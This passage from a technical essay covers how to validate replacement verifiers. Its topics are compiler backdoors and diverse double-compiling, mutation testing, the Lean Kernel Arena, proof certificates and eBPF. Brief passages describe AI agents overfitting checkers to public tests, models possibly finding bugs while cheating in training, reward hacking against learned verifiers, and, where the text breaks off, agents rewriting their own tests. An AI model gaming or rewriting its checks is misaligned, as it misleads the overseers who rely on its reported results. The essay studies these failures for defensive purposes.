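Two verifiers can also share an error because someone planted it in a tool that both depend on. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could carry a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. Applied to a verifier, the attack works as follows:

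1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the verifier. Whenever the compiler translates the verifier, it inserts a backdoor that makes the verifier accept certain bad changes.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler translates itself, it inserts both additions into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the resulting machine code as the team's compiler.
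4. The attacker restores the original source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the verifier will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the installed version detects that source and reinserts the backdoor. If the team uses this compiler to build two separately written verifiers, and the attacker has designed the backdoor to target both, they will accept the same bad changes.

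An infected compiler can pass the obvious test, which is to have it translate its own source and check that the result matches the installed version. The attacker built it to reproduce itself, so a pass is no better evidence than a verifier's approval of itself.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to expose this attack. Here *A* is the suspect compiler's machine code, *S* is its source code, and *T* is the second compiler.

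1. Compile *S* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. This shows only that *A* can reproduce itself.
2. Compile *S* with *T*, and call the result *B*. The machine code of *B* will usually differ from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way. But if *T* has translated *S* correctly, *B* does what *S* instructs a compiler to do.
3. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*, and call the result *C*.
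4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is a faithful translation of *S*, then *A* and *B* are two versions of the same compiler. Their machine code differs, but both follow the instructions in *S*, so they must produce identical output when they translate *S*. The first step confirmed that *A* outputs itself, and *B* outputs *C*, so *C* and *A* must match. If *A* contains a backdoor that isn't in *S*, then *B* has neither the backdoor nor any instructions to insert it, so *C* doesn't contain it and differs from *A*.

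The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It can be slow, have bugs that don't affect *S*, or even contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. The method does rest on several narrower assumptions:

- *T* must translate *S* correctly and must not insert the same backdoor as *A*.
- The compiler that *S* describes must always produce the same output from the same input. If it adds the current time to its output, for example, *C* and *A* will differ without any attack.
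- *S* must include everything that goes into the compiler, including its libraries.
- The computer and the comparison program must not hide a difference. Running the steps on separate machines makes this less likely.

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, since a bug in *T* or a violated assumption could also cause one. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but the source may still contain bugs or backdoors, so people still have to read it.

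An attacker can defeat the method by corrupting both compilers, but this is harder than getting a bad proof past two proof checkers, because both checkers need only accept it. For *C* to match an infected *A*, two rounds of compilation starting with the second compiler, *T*, must produce the same malicious machine code, bit for bit. Two unrelated faults are very unlikely to do that, so the attacker would have to prepare *T* for this particular backdoor. A team can make that harder by choosing a compiler the attacker had no reason to expect, such as an old one from another supplier.

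A team can lower the risk of a shared failure by picking a second verifier built with a different compiler. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so a backdoor in Lean's compiler could corrupt both Lean4Lean and the parts of Lean that the same compiler builds. An attacker would need another way to compromise nanoda, which is written in Rust.

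## Test cases that tell a sound verifier from an unsound one

If a team knows the right answer for some input, it can run each verifier on that input and compare its verdict with the answer. Unlike a cross-check, this exposes a mistake even if both verifiers make it.

A distinguishing case is an input with a known right answer on which a sound verifier and a faulty one give different verdicts. Most inputs don't qualify. In the example of 100 proposed changes, suppose experts have established which changes are good. Both verifiers correctly reject 32 bad changes and accept 45 good ones, so tests made from those 77 changes give no reason to prefer either. If the team picked 20 of the 100 changes at random as tests, about 15 would come from those 77. The sample would have a 20% chance of including the one bad change that only the new verifier accepts.

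The number of tests matters less than the number of different faults they can expose. Suppose again that a new verifier is sound with probability 0.7, and that the other 0.3 is spread evenly over ten possible faults. A sound verifier passes every test, and each useful test always exposes one particular fault. The table gives the probability that the verifier is sound after it passes.

| Tests passed | Tests that faulty verifiers pass too | Tests for the same fault | Tests for different faults |
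|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Passing a test for the tenth fault would raise the probability to 1, but only because the example assumes no other faults are possible.

### Mutation testing

A team can find out which faults its tests would expose by planting some. In mutation testing, the team makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant produces a wrong result on that test. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

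In Ganesan's gate, an edit may not lower a score by more than 0.03. One mutant could omit this rule, another could change the limit to 0.3, and a third could wrongly reject a drop of exactly 0.03.

| Test case | Right verdict | Rule omitted | Limit of 0.3 | Exactly 0.03 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score drops by 0.5 | Reject | Killed | Survives | Survives |
| Score drops by 0.04 | Reject | Killed | Killed | Survives |
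| Score drops by 0.03 | Accept | Survives | Survives | Killed |

The obvious test, a large drop, kills one of the three mutants. The two tests near the limit together kill all three, so the obvious test is redundant. Some mutants survive every possible test because the error never changes a verdict, for example when it removes a check that a later check repeats.

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) applied the method to his own verifier, which checks packages of evidence for claims about AI agents. An outside engineer had shown that it accepted a package with false headline numbers. After fixing this, Hill found four more faults by hand. Before fixing those, he counted 112 places in the code where the verifier could refuse a package and deleted them one at a time. Every test still passed after 75 of the deletions. The 16 tampered packages he had built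 to prove that the verifier could refuse caught only 10 of the deletions on their own.

Hill then fixed the four faults and wrote tests for them. The fixes added new refusals to the code, and the tests now caught 39 of 119 deletions, so the score stayed at 33%. Writing a test for each untested refusal raised the score to 94%, and later to 100% of 146 deletions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second approach took a different amount of effort and aimed directly at what the score measures. But it suggests that a team that only adds a test for each bug it finds may leave most of its verifier untested.

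If real faults resemble the planted ones, the share of mutants that survive is an estimate of *b*, the chance that an unsound verifier passes. With the earlier figures, passing Hill's original tests would raise the probability that the verifier is sound from 0.70 to 0.78, and passing the set that scored 94% would raise it to 0.98.

However, real faults may not resemble planted ones. The outside engineer found another way to get a package wrongly accepted in the version that scored 100%. Deleting existing checks cannot reveal that a necessary check was never written. Hill also reports that his measuring tools indicated success seven times without measuring anything, including once with a perfect score.

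Mutation testing can also find gaps in a formal proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write proof checkers and prove them correct. One mutant swapped the commands that report success and failure, so it printed "verified" whenever it rejected something, yet it still passed formal verification. The proof had covered the decision but not how the checker reported it, so the project extended the proof to cover both. The project also planted defects across its whole process. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules for the agents let defects through in six places.

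### Where the right answers come from

Taking a test's expected answer from the new verifier is self-validation, while taking it from the old one only checks whether the two agree. Software engineers call the need for another source of expected answers the oracle problem.

Purported proofs of "False" are unusually good test cases for proof checkers. No sound checker accepts one, so acceptance shows that something is wrong without anyone having to locate an invalid step. In principle, the checker could be correctly following inconsistent rules, though Carneiro's consistency argument makes that unlikely for Lean. If the rules were inconsistent, nobody could rely on the checker's verdicts anyway.

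A software gate has no equivalent of "False", but a team can construct cases whose answers it knows. For example, it can make a good change bad by adding a line that deletes one of the gate's tests. It can also construct cases that test for false rejections. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) describes taking programs that a verifier had accepted and altering details of their syntax without changing their meaning. The verifier should accept the altered programs too. Bad cases need more care, because a random edit to a valid proof can leave it valid.

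For other test cases, a short proof by hand establishes the correct answer. One invalid Lean proof works only if the checker concludes that a certain quantity plus one is always less than or equal to the quantity itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* explains that the proof should be rejected because setting the variables to zero would make 1 less than or equal to 0. Nanoda, the separately written checker, once accepted the proof.

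The specification can also determine the expected answer to a test case. Under AWS's rules, a request that one policy allows and another denies must fail, whatever either engine does with it. Lean's rules are less settled, and when Joachim Breitner started a public test suite for Lean checkers, he had little to use as a specification except the official kernel's behaviour. Thomas, one of the two programmers in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, would like Lean to have a written theory instead of one defined by whatever the kernel accepts. Until it does, some expected answers would just be whatever the official kernel outputs.

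### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner's suite, the Lean Kernel Arena, opened in January 2026. According to *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026), the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains it. The Arena runs many checkers on the same files of exported proofs. On 28 November 2026 it had 36 checker entries, some of them versions of the same program, in languages that included Rust, COBOL and Fortran. Its test cases fell into three groups:

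- 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject.
- 150 valid proofs, which a checker should accept. The largest is Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in a file of 5.9 GB.
- 30 cases with no settled answer, which don't affect the scores. The official kernel and the fastest entry give opposite verdicts on 11 of them.

More than half of the cases belong to a tutorial that tests one feature of Lean's logic at a time, for people writing a new checker. A checker may decline a case that it doesn't support, and crashes and timeouts count as declining. The Arena ranks the entries by four measures, using each one only to break ties in those before it:

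1. The fewest invalid proofs accepted.
2. The fewest valid proofs rejected.
3. The least computing time on Mathlib, with entries that cannot finish it placed below those that can.
4. The fewest cases declined.

Fifteen entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another 12 accepted none but declined to judge between 1 and 21 of them. The remaining nine accepted between one and six each. Declining can make a checker look better than it is. The entries nanoclo and canonical-min each accepted two invalid proofs, but nanoclo judged all 97 and canonical-min only 38, so their false acceptance rates were 2% and 5%.

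The 29 false acceptances involved only 14 of the 97 proofs. No current entry falsely accepts any of the other 83, although a future one might. Those 83 also guard against the return of old bugs.

Another of the nine, vow-lean-kernel, accepted two of the invalid proofs, even though Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that version as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

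The fastest entry, nano-lean, checked Mathlib in 63 seconds of computing time, about 32 times as fast as the official kernel, which took almost 34 minutes. It also judged all 247 settled cases correctly. Another entry, rpylean, was 21 times as fast as the official kernel but ranked 33rd because it accepted four invalid proofs.

Such speeds make it especially important to test with invalid proofs. A checker can save time by skipping a necessary comparison, and valid proofs will never reveal this, because the comparison would have succeeded anyway. A team that tested only with valid proofs and chose the fastest checker would therefore favour checkers that skip too much. Several of the Arena's speed tests pair an invalid proof with a similar valid one.

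Some shortcuts are harmless. Sonanoda, a modified version of nanoda, doesn't compare the types of two proofs when other facts already guarantee that the types match. In the Arena's tests as of June 2026, it took about half as long as the official kernel on Mathlib and rejected all 49 invalid proofs then in the suite. But the suite has almost doubled in size since then, and showing that the shortcut is safe on every proof requires an argument about the logic.

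One of those 49 rejections had nothing to do with the proof. Sonanoda stopped with an error because the file lacked a field it expected. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* warns that the Arena records every failure of nanoda as a rejection, so a result scored as correct may be a crash. A paired valid proof also helps reveal these failures, since a checker that cannot read the format will probably fail on both files. A suite needs valid proofs for the same reason, since a program that rejects everything, such as a dummy the Arena has included, gets every invalid proof right.

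The Arena tests only the kernel, which is one part of the trusted base. It could not have caught the string-handling fault that Trail of Bits found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, because that fault was outside the kernel.

### A rule compared with itself

The Arena's test "nat-rec-rules" catches a checker that validates a proof file using the file's own unchecked rules. When a proof file defines a type of object, such as the natural numbers, it also supplies rules for calculating with functions on that type. A rule might state how to get a function's value at *n* + 1 from its value at *n*. The checker should work out the correct rules from the definition and compare them with the ones in the file.

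Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a checker that compares the supplied rules with themselves, so the comparison succeeds whether the rules are right or wrong. This is Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, and it makes TV zero in the earlier bound.

Ordinary use would not reveal the fault. Lean writes correct rules into the files it exports, so the faulty comparison and a proper one give the same result on every unaltered export, including all of Mathlib. The test file contains an incorrect rule for the natural numbers that leads to a contradiction. A checker that derives the rules itself detects the mismatch and rejects the file.

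Nanoda accepted this proof until its developers learned of the fault and fixed it. In November, 35 of the 36 entries rejected the file and one declined it. Anyone reviewing a new verifier can look for the same mistake by checking whether the two sides of each comparison in the code come from different sources.

### AI models as a source of cases

Breitner wrote a simple checker, invited people to break it, and offered a drink for each success, since every hole meant a test was missing. AI models now do much of the searching for such holes.

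In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of a contradiction in several proof checkers. He found seven in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and some in alternative Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. This doesn't show that Lean was sounder than Rocq, because the model had more expert help with some systems than with others. The official kernel's clean result also turned out to be weak evidence of its soundness, since people found soundness bugs in it that summer.

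Other finds have gone straight into test suites. Anthony Wang used the AI system Aristotle to find an invalid proof that became a test case in Lean Kernel Arena. After Daniel Selsam reported that the official kernel's answers could depend on earlier comparisons, an OpenAI agent used the fault to produce two distinct false proofs. The Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which covers this fault, lists four versions of the official kernel that accepted the false proof, the latest from August. The entry rpylean also accepted it at first, but its November version rejected it. The Arena also has a test based on the false Collatz disproof, which one of the 36 entries still accepts.

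These cases are useful no matter how they were found. Lean's release notes attribute Selsam's three finds to adversarial testing with AI. Max, the other programmer in the bet, thinks it's unclear whether OpenAI's models were looking for all the bugs they found or discovered some while cheating in training. Nobody has to trust the model, because anyone can run the checker on the proof of "False".

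Besides testing for the reported faults, the developers added a pass that checks the calculation rules the kernel generates, which should also catch some related, undiscovered faults. This is closer to Hill's more successful approach than to writing a test for each known bug.

Some bugs cannot become Arena cases. The one Patrick Hulin found requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so an exported proof file cannot trigger it.

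### Tests that developers have already seen

Anyone can download the Arena's smaller cases, including all 97 invalid proofs. This helps developers, but it also lets them adjust a checker until it passes, even if it is still unsound. In an extreme case, a program could recognise the 97 files and reject only those. An AI agent rewarded for its checker's score could end up doing something similar without anyone intending it.

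Even without such fitting, passing old tests is weak evidence that a verifier will pass new ones. Version 4.28.0 of Lean's official kernel rejects the wrong rule in "nat-rec-rules", but it accepts the false proofs in two cases that came from bugs found later.

A team can hold back some cases and have someone other than the new verifier's developer run them. Each reported result reveals a little about the hidden cases, so a developer who can submit many versions will gradually learn what they contain. The tester can slow this by limiting the number of attempts and reporting only an overall result.

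Fresh cases avoid the problem because nobody could have fitted the verifier to them. In Philipp's project, a separate agent reruns every test before the project accepts a component, and often writes a new counterexample. If a verifier passes all of its public tests but only 15 of 20 fresh ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the public set. If it passes all 20, its failure rate on cases of the same kind is below 14% with 95% confidence. This limit is loose and doesn't apply to other kinds of cases.

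Keeping the test cases secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the expected answers are right. A team can keep its cases secret until it has decided whether to accept the verifier and then publish them, as long as it writes new ones for the next verifier.

### The experimenter's regress

A more basic objection is that scoring a verifier on tests with known answers requires people to already know which proofs are valid, and people who know that don't need the verifier.

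The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detectors worked, they needed to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect, but to know that, they needed a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not end such a dispute, and that scientists settled it partly by social means, such as judging one another's reputations.

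Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument with a signal they already understand. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses of known energy into detectors and compared methods of analysing the output. Their method found the pulses more reliably than the one Weber preferred. They could make this comparison without knowing whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial signal is enough like the real one, and Weber could say his method suited real waves better.

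Franklin's reply works well for verifiers. A team needs to know the answers to only some submissions, which it can construct to have known answers or judge by hand, before using the verifier on submissions that nobody has judged. Collins's objection still applies to planted faults, as Hill's perfect score shows, and to any attempt to infer from passed tests that a verifier is sound. It doesn't apply to an accepted proof of "False", because that is a real false acceptance rather than a substitute for one.

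The regress is harder to avoid when people disagree about the right answer or have no independent way to find it. The Arena leaves its 30 unsettled cases out of the scores for this reason. A gate for a self-improving agent has a larger share of such cases. A team can easily construct a change that deletes a test, but it may have no way to know whether a subtle change to the agent's instructions will make the agent worse months later.

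## Certificates that a small independent program can check

A certificate is data supplied with a particular verdict that lets a simpler program confirm it. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, for example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate. Anyone can multiply them to check the verdict, no matter how the program found them or whether it makes mistakes on other numbers. Unlike test cases, which need inputs whose right answers people already know, certificates also work for inputs that nobody has judged before.

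A team that wants sound verdicts can prove once that its verifier is sound, as Milawa's users do, or demand a certificate for each verdict. The proof covers all future verdicts, but only for one version of the code. With certificates, the program that produces them can change every day or even belong to an attacker.

Certificates therefore make some replacements much easier. A team that keeps the same certificate checker can replace the program that searches for answers without showing that the new one is sound. If the checker is sound, a faulty search program can only produce bad certificates, which the checker rejects, or none at all. The team only has to measure how fast the new program is and how often it succeeds.

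### A certificate checked by hand

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet all of them. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If the solver finds suitable values, they are the certificate, because anyone can check them against the clauses. If it reports that no such values exist, there are no values to check. The second answer is often the important one, for instance when the clauses describe a possible attack on a computer system.

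These four clauses cannot all be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables, one can try all four combinations of values and see that each breaks a clause. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a solver has to justify its answer in another way. Philipp gives this two-step certificate for the example:

| Step | New clause | Clauses to use, in order | How to confirm it |
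|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | Empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true. That makes clause 4 false. |

At each step, the checker uses a procedure called unit propagation. It assumes that the new clause is false and goes through the listed clauses in order. Each clause except the last must leave only one possible value for some variable, and the last must come out false. The assumption then leads to a contradiction, so the new clause follows from the earlier ones. An empty clause has no alternatives and can never be true, so if it follows from the original clauses, they cannot all be true.

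Without clause 4, setting x and y to true satisfies the other three clauses, so a sound checker must reject any certificate that claims they are unsatisfiable. This one fails at step 6, because clauses 5 and 3 give both variables a value without making any clause false.

### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) traces the standard formats for these certificates. DRAT, from 2014, lists the new clauses but not the earlier clauses that justify them, so the checker has to search for those. LRAT adds that list, shown in the third column of the table above, so its checker doesn't need to search and is simple enough to prove correct. Both formats let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs. They also allow some new clauses that don't follow from the old ones, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

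*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes an early verified checker that took less than nine seconds to confirm a certificate that added 68,667 clauses, almost as fast as unverified checking. The developers of another checker, cake_lpr (2021), verified it in HOL4, the prover that Davis and Myreen used for Milawa, and the guarantee extends to the machine code.

Philipp's AI agents have since written an LRAT checker in Rust and proved it sound. The checker has 7,677 lines, but the Isabelle specification of what it must guarantee has only 26. The table compares it with three other checkers, using Philipp's timings from one laptop. The figure for cake_lpr comes from a smaller set of certificates.

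| Checker | Relative time | Proved sound? | Known false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp's | 1 | Yes, assuming that the Rust compiler is correct | None reported |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | About 1 | No | Accepted a certificate that misused a clause that is always true |
| cake_lpr | About 8 | Yes, down to the machine code | None reported |
| lrat-check | About 12 | No | Accepted an empty clause with no justification |

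A checker for a simple format can still be wrong. Philipp also found a fault in drat-trim, a widely used DRAT checker. One of his test problems had two compatible clauses, "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false", and the file wrote the second as "-010". Because of the leading zero, drat-trim read the number in base eight, which turned 10 into 8. It therefore accepted a proof that the two clauses could not both be true.

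Certificates can also be very large. Szeider's tool turns an LRAT certificate into a Lean theorem, and he used it on 174 terabytes of certificates for one geometry problem. The tool checks each certificate while the solver is writing it, stores none of it, and needs memory only for the clauses still in use. On a 491-gigabyte certificate, these were never more than 0.2% of all the clauses added, and the tool used less than 4 gigabytes of memory.

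The tool's soundness theorem covers every possible data stream, so a garbled or malicious certificate can only make the check fail. But on a 276-megabyte certificate, the tool took about 15 times as much computing time as the fastest verified checker in Szeider's comparison. It also relies on Lean's unverified compiler and on 171 lines of code that read the stream.

### Letting Linux accept more programs

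Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel. This kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. A verifier inside it first checks that each program uses memory safely and eventually stops. The verifier approximates values, for example by tracking the range a number must lie in, and sometimes rejects a safe program because the approximation is too loose. A more precise analysis would accept more safe programs, but it would add complicated code to a verifier whose bugs can let malicious programs in.

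A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) proposed moving most of this complexity out of the kernel. In this approach, called proof-carrying code in the slides, each application would supply a proof that its program is safe, and the kernel would only check the proof. The kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof, and developers can choose how to find the proof.

Sun (2025) describes a more limited design in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a proposal to the Linux developers. It keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program:

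1. The verifier goes back through the instructions that led to the problem.
2. It records exactly what they compute, without approximating.
3. From this record, it derives a condition that would make it safe to continue, for example that the program can never reach the faulty instruction.
4. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of the condition and sends it back.
5. A checker inside the kernel goes through the proof. If every step is valid, the verifier continues.

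In Sun's example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and replaces every bit with the number's sign bit, which gives 0 or −1. It then keeps only the bits that are also set in −134, so the result is 0 or −134. The program reaches a faulty instruction only if this result equals −136, which is impossible. But the verifier's approximation of the result includes −136, so without a proof it would reject the program. The solver proved in 715 steps that the program never reaches the instruction. The proof was about 17 kilobytes, and the kernel's checker accepted it.

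With this method, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code and 50 rules, while the kind of solver that finds the proofs has more than 500,000 lines.

Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains this part of Linux, commented that many of the failures among the 512 programs were similar, though he said his comment was not yet a review. Sun (2025) replied that he had started with 1,588 compiled files and removed those that the verifier analysed in the same way.

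The proposal keeps the solver outside the trusted base but adds the proof checker and the code that records what the instructions compute. It also changes about 1,400 lines of the verifier itself. If the recording code got an instruction wrong, the solver could return a valid proof of the wrong condition. Sun tested the checker on proofs from the solver cvc5, but as with the Lean checkers, genuine proofs rarely reveal a missing check.

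Sun's method also can't correct the existing verifier's false acceptances, because the verifier never requires a proof for a program it accepts. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues have worked on false acceptances for four years by proving that the verifier's operations for tracking values are correct. They found that some of these operations are unsound by themselves but a later step corrects their errors. A developer who removed that step to save time could therefore make the verifier unsound.

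Other designs check a proof for the whole program. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) uses annotations that programmers add to their code to produce a proof, which a small checker then checks. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes an early prototype that handles loops with certificates. Each certificate contains a claim about a loop, such as that a position never passes the end of the data. The checker confirms that the claim is true at the start, that each pass through the loop keeps it true, and that it implies every memory access is safe. The existing verifier, by contrast, may have to explore such a loop repeatedly.

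Fink's prototype covers only some eBPF programs. The checker and the program that produces the proofs also need a shared definition of safety that changes as Linux changes. Fink considers it an open question whether developers can maintain such a definition.

### Why Lean proofs need exporting

Lean also separates search from checking. Its tactics and other tools find a proof, and the kernel checks it. The kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. If the kernel runs in the same process, those programs can reach the kernel's memory and change what it checks.

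In January 2026, Hanson posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. His file created a malformed object in memory and presented it to the kernel as an ordinary number. The kernel's fast arithmetic code then returned contradictory results about the object's size, and the proof used that contradiction. Two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof.

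Lean's comparator tool rejected the proof because it exports proofs as text and then rebuilds them from that text. The text could not represent the malformed object, so an ordinary number took its place and the proof no longer worked. SafeVerify read Lean's compiled files, which can hold the malformed object just as it was in memory.

About five and a half hours after Hanson's post, SafeVerify's developer released a fix that detects the kind of unsafe definition Hanson had used. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued that attackers could almost certainly build other malformed files, and that a checker is reliably safe only if it doesn't load compiled files from strangers. He regards everyday Lean as a fast system for well-meaning users and thinks its weaknesses against hostile users may be impossible to fix.

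Exporting a proof and checking it in a separate process protects against a class of attacks, including some that nobody has found yet. For example, Lean reports that the kernel bug Patrick Hulin found did not affect comparator users. But exporting doesn't help when the kernel wrongly accepts a properly exported proof, as it did with the false Collatz disproof.

Lean FRO plans to make external checking routine for every user between September 2026 and February 2027. Its roadmap describes three forms of a new command:

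- `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel.
- `lake check` with the name of another kernel, such as nanoda, uses that kernel instead.
- `lake check --paranoid` uses every kernel that comes with Lean, including new ones from independent developers.

The plan also adds a way to build a project without checking its proofs, so that users can check them with whichever kernel they prefer. This makes it clearer what each command guarantees, but until someone runs the check, no kernel has confirmed anything in the project. Using several kernels doesn't have to take much longer, because the fastest programs in the Lean Kernel Arena need only a small fraction of the official kernel's time. De Moura expects that a bug will very rarely affect every kernel, though Lean4Lean, one of the kernels he lists as independent, had the same bug as the official kernel that led to the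 false Collatz disproof.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A certificate confirms the statement that the checker read, which may not be the one people intended. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, and Lean accepts the proof because 1 × 0 is 0. The proof also passes lean4checker. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but anyone who reads only the second line will think Lean has proved something false.

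Rute proposed that someone other than the proof's author write a reference statement, and that a program confirm it matches the statement in the submitted proof. Comparator works this way. It builds the reference statement and the submitted proof in isolated environments, exports both, and checks that the statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. People still have to check that the reference statement is right.

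The same problem occurs when software translates a question for a solver. Philipp describes a fault in Sundance, a new solver for checking programs. A user can give a solver a temporary condition, withdraw it, and add another. In his example, the user withdrew x = 1 and then added x = 2. Setting x to 2 was therefore a solution, but Sundance kept the first condition and reported that no solution existed. Its certificate validly showed that x cannot be both 1 and 2, and Philipp's verified checker accepted it.

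The checker should therefore read the original question itself and confirm that the certificate answers it. Philipp's checkers for this type of problem do this. Szeider goes further and recommends using Lean to write both the translation from the mathematical problem to clauses and a proof that the translation is correct. A mistake in the translation would then make the proof fail. People would only have to judge whether the Lean statement of the original problem means what they intended.

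### Verdicts without certificates

If a checker rejects a certificate, the solver's answer may still be right, because the certificate may contain a mistake or use reasoning that the checker doesn't support. In Philipp's tests of clingo, a solver for logic programs, 322 of 16,015 runs used options for which clingo could not write a certificate, and another 31 didn't produce a valid one. After Sun's change, 109 of the 512 eBPF programs still failed, but this doesn't show that any of them is unsafe.

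SAT solvers are unusual because they can give a certificate for either answer, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Many verifiers reject a submission only because they couldn't confirm that it was safe. A gate for software changes can sometimes do better by supplying a failing test, which anyone can rerun. Without such evidence, a proposer cannot tell a false rejection from a correct one.

A proof of soundness doesn't rule out false rejections. Philipp points out that a checker built to reject valid proofs whenever a hidden signal appears would still satisfy his soundness theorem. To rule this out, a team would need to prove that the checker is also complete for certificates in its format, or at least test it on many valid ones.

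A gate that requires a certificate will also reject good changes that nobody can produce one for. Some judgments, such as whether an explanation is helpful, have no known form of certificate.

### Replacing the certificate checker

The certificate checker is itself a verifier, and a team may want to replace it because it has a bug, runs slowly or doesn't support a new kind of proof step. The methods from the earlier sections apply, and they are easier to use on a small program with an exact specification. Sun notes that the rules in his checker are independent of one another, so a reviewer can consider each new rule separately, though each still needs careful review.

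Philipp's checkers for logic programs grew in stages, each adding new kinds of proof steps. At every stage, his agents proved that the new checker gives the same verdicts as the previous one on certificates in the older format, so the team doesn't have to recheck those certificates. They also proved that verdicts on certificates with the new steps are sound.

Without such a proof, a team can run the new checker on stored certificates and compare its verdicts with the old ones. The team should also include invalid certificates in the test. This comparison is possible only if someone kept the certificates. Szeider's method stores nothing, so using a different checker means solving the whole problem again. Stored files can also become unavailable. An earlier project produced almost 200 terabytes of proof and offered a 68-gigabyte archive from which others could repeat the work, but by August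 2026 the link no longer worked.

A new checker may also depend on the kind of program it is meant to check. For example, Verus, the tool that proved Philipp's fast checkers correct, relies on a solver called z3. A wrong answer from z3 could have hidden a fault in the checkers, so his agents modified z3 to write certificates and had the project's own checkers confirm all 3,726 of its answers, including 1,394 about the correctness of one of those checkers. This took about as long as the original verification.

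The fast checker's approval of the certificates about itself would be self-validation, so the evidence for it comes from a second checker, which doesn't rely on Verus or z3 and also accepted the certificate for every answer. The agents generated this second checker from definitions that they had proved sound in Isabelle, a separate and long-established prover. The evidence therefore depends on Isabelle, and also on the translation from Rust code into questions for z3. Philipp checked the last step of that translation separately, but the earlier steps remain in the trusted base. He knows of three bugs in them that can make Verus accept a false claim, although the code of his checkers doesn't use the features involved.

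## AI models as verifiers, where no certificate exists

A solver can supply a certificate when it reports that a set of clauses has no solution. Nobody knows how to supply one for the claim that an explanation is clear, that a proof written in English has no gaps, or that a change will make an agent more useful. Teams often give such questions to AI models, in three main ways:

- A reward model takes a submission and returns a score. Developers train it on examples that people have rated, then use its scores to train other models.
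- An AI judge is a language model that reads a submission and some instructions and writes a verdict. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use judges to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards.
- An agent writes tests, and an ordinary program runs them.

An AI model's verdict usually comes with nothing that a simple program could confirm. Rerunning a reward model on the same submission gives the same score whether or not the score is right. A judge model can explain its verdict, but checking the explanation takes the same kind of judgment as checking the submission. Tests come closest to a certificate, because anyone can rerun them to confirm that a submission passed, but rerunning them doesn't show that they check the right things.

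Learned verifiers also become less reliable as models train against them. Chen and colleagues describe the well-known result that if a model trains against a reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while the real quality of its work peaks and then falls. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that every substitute for a formal check, including human raters, eventually fails this way.

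### Agents that rewrote their own tests

Guo and colleagues, whose bound limits any gate that relies on an agent's own evidence, also measured how misleading that evidence can be. In their experiments, language models wrote programs that play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests, and the model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The tests gave the program a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the real score by running the final program through 30 complete games under conditions hidden from the model, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

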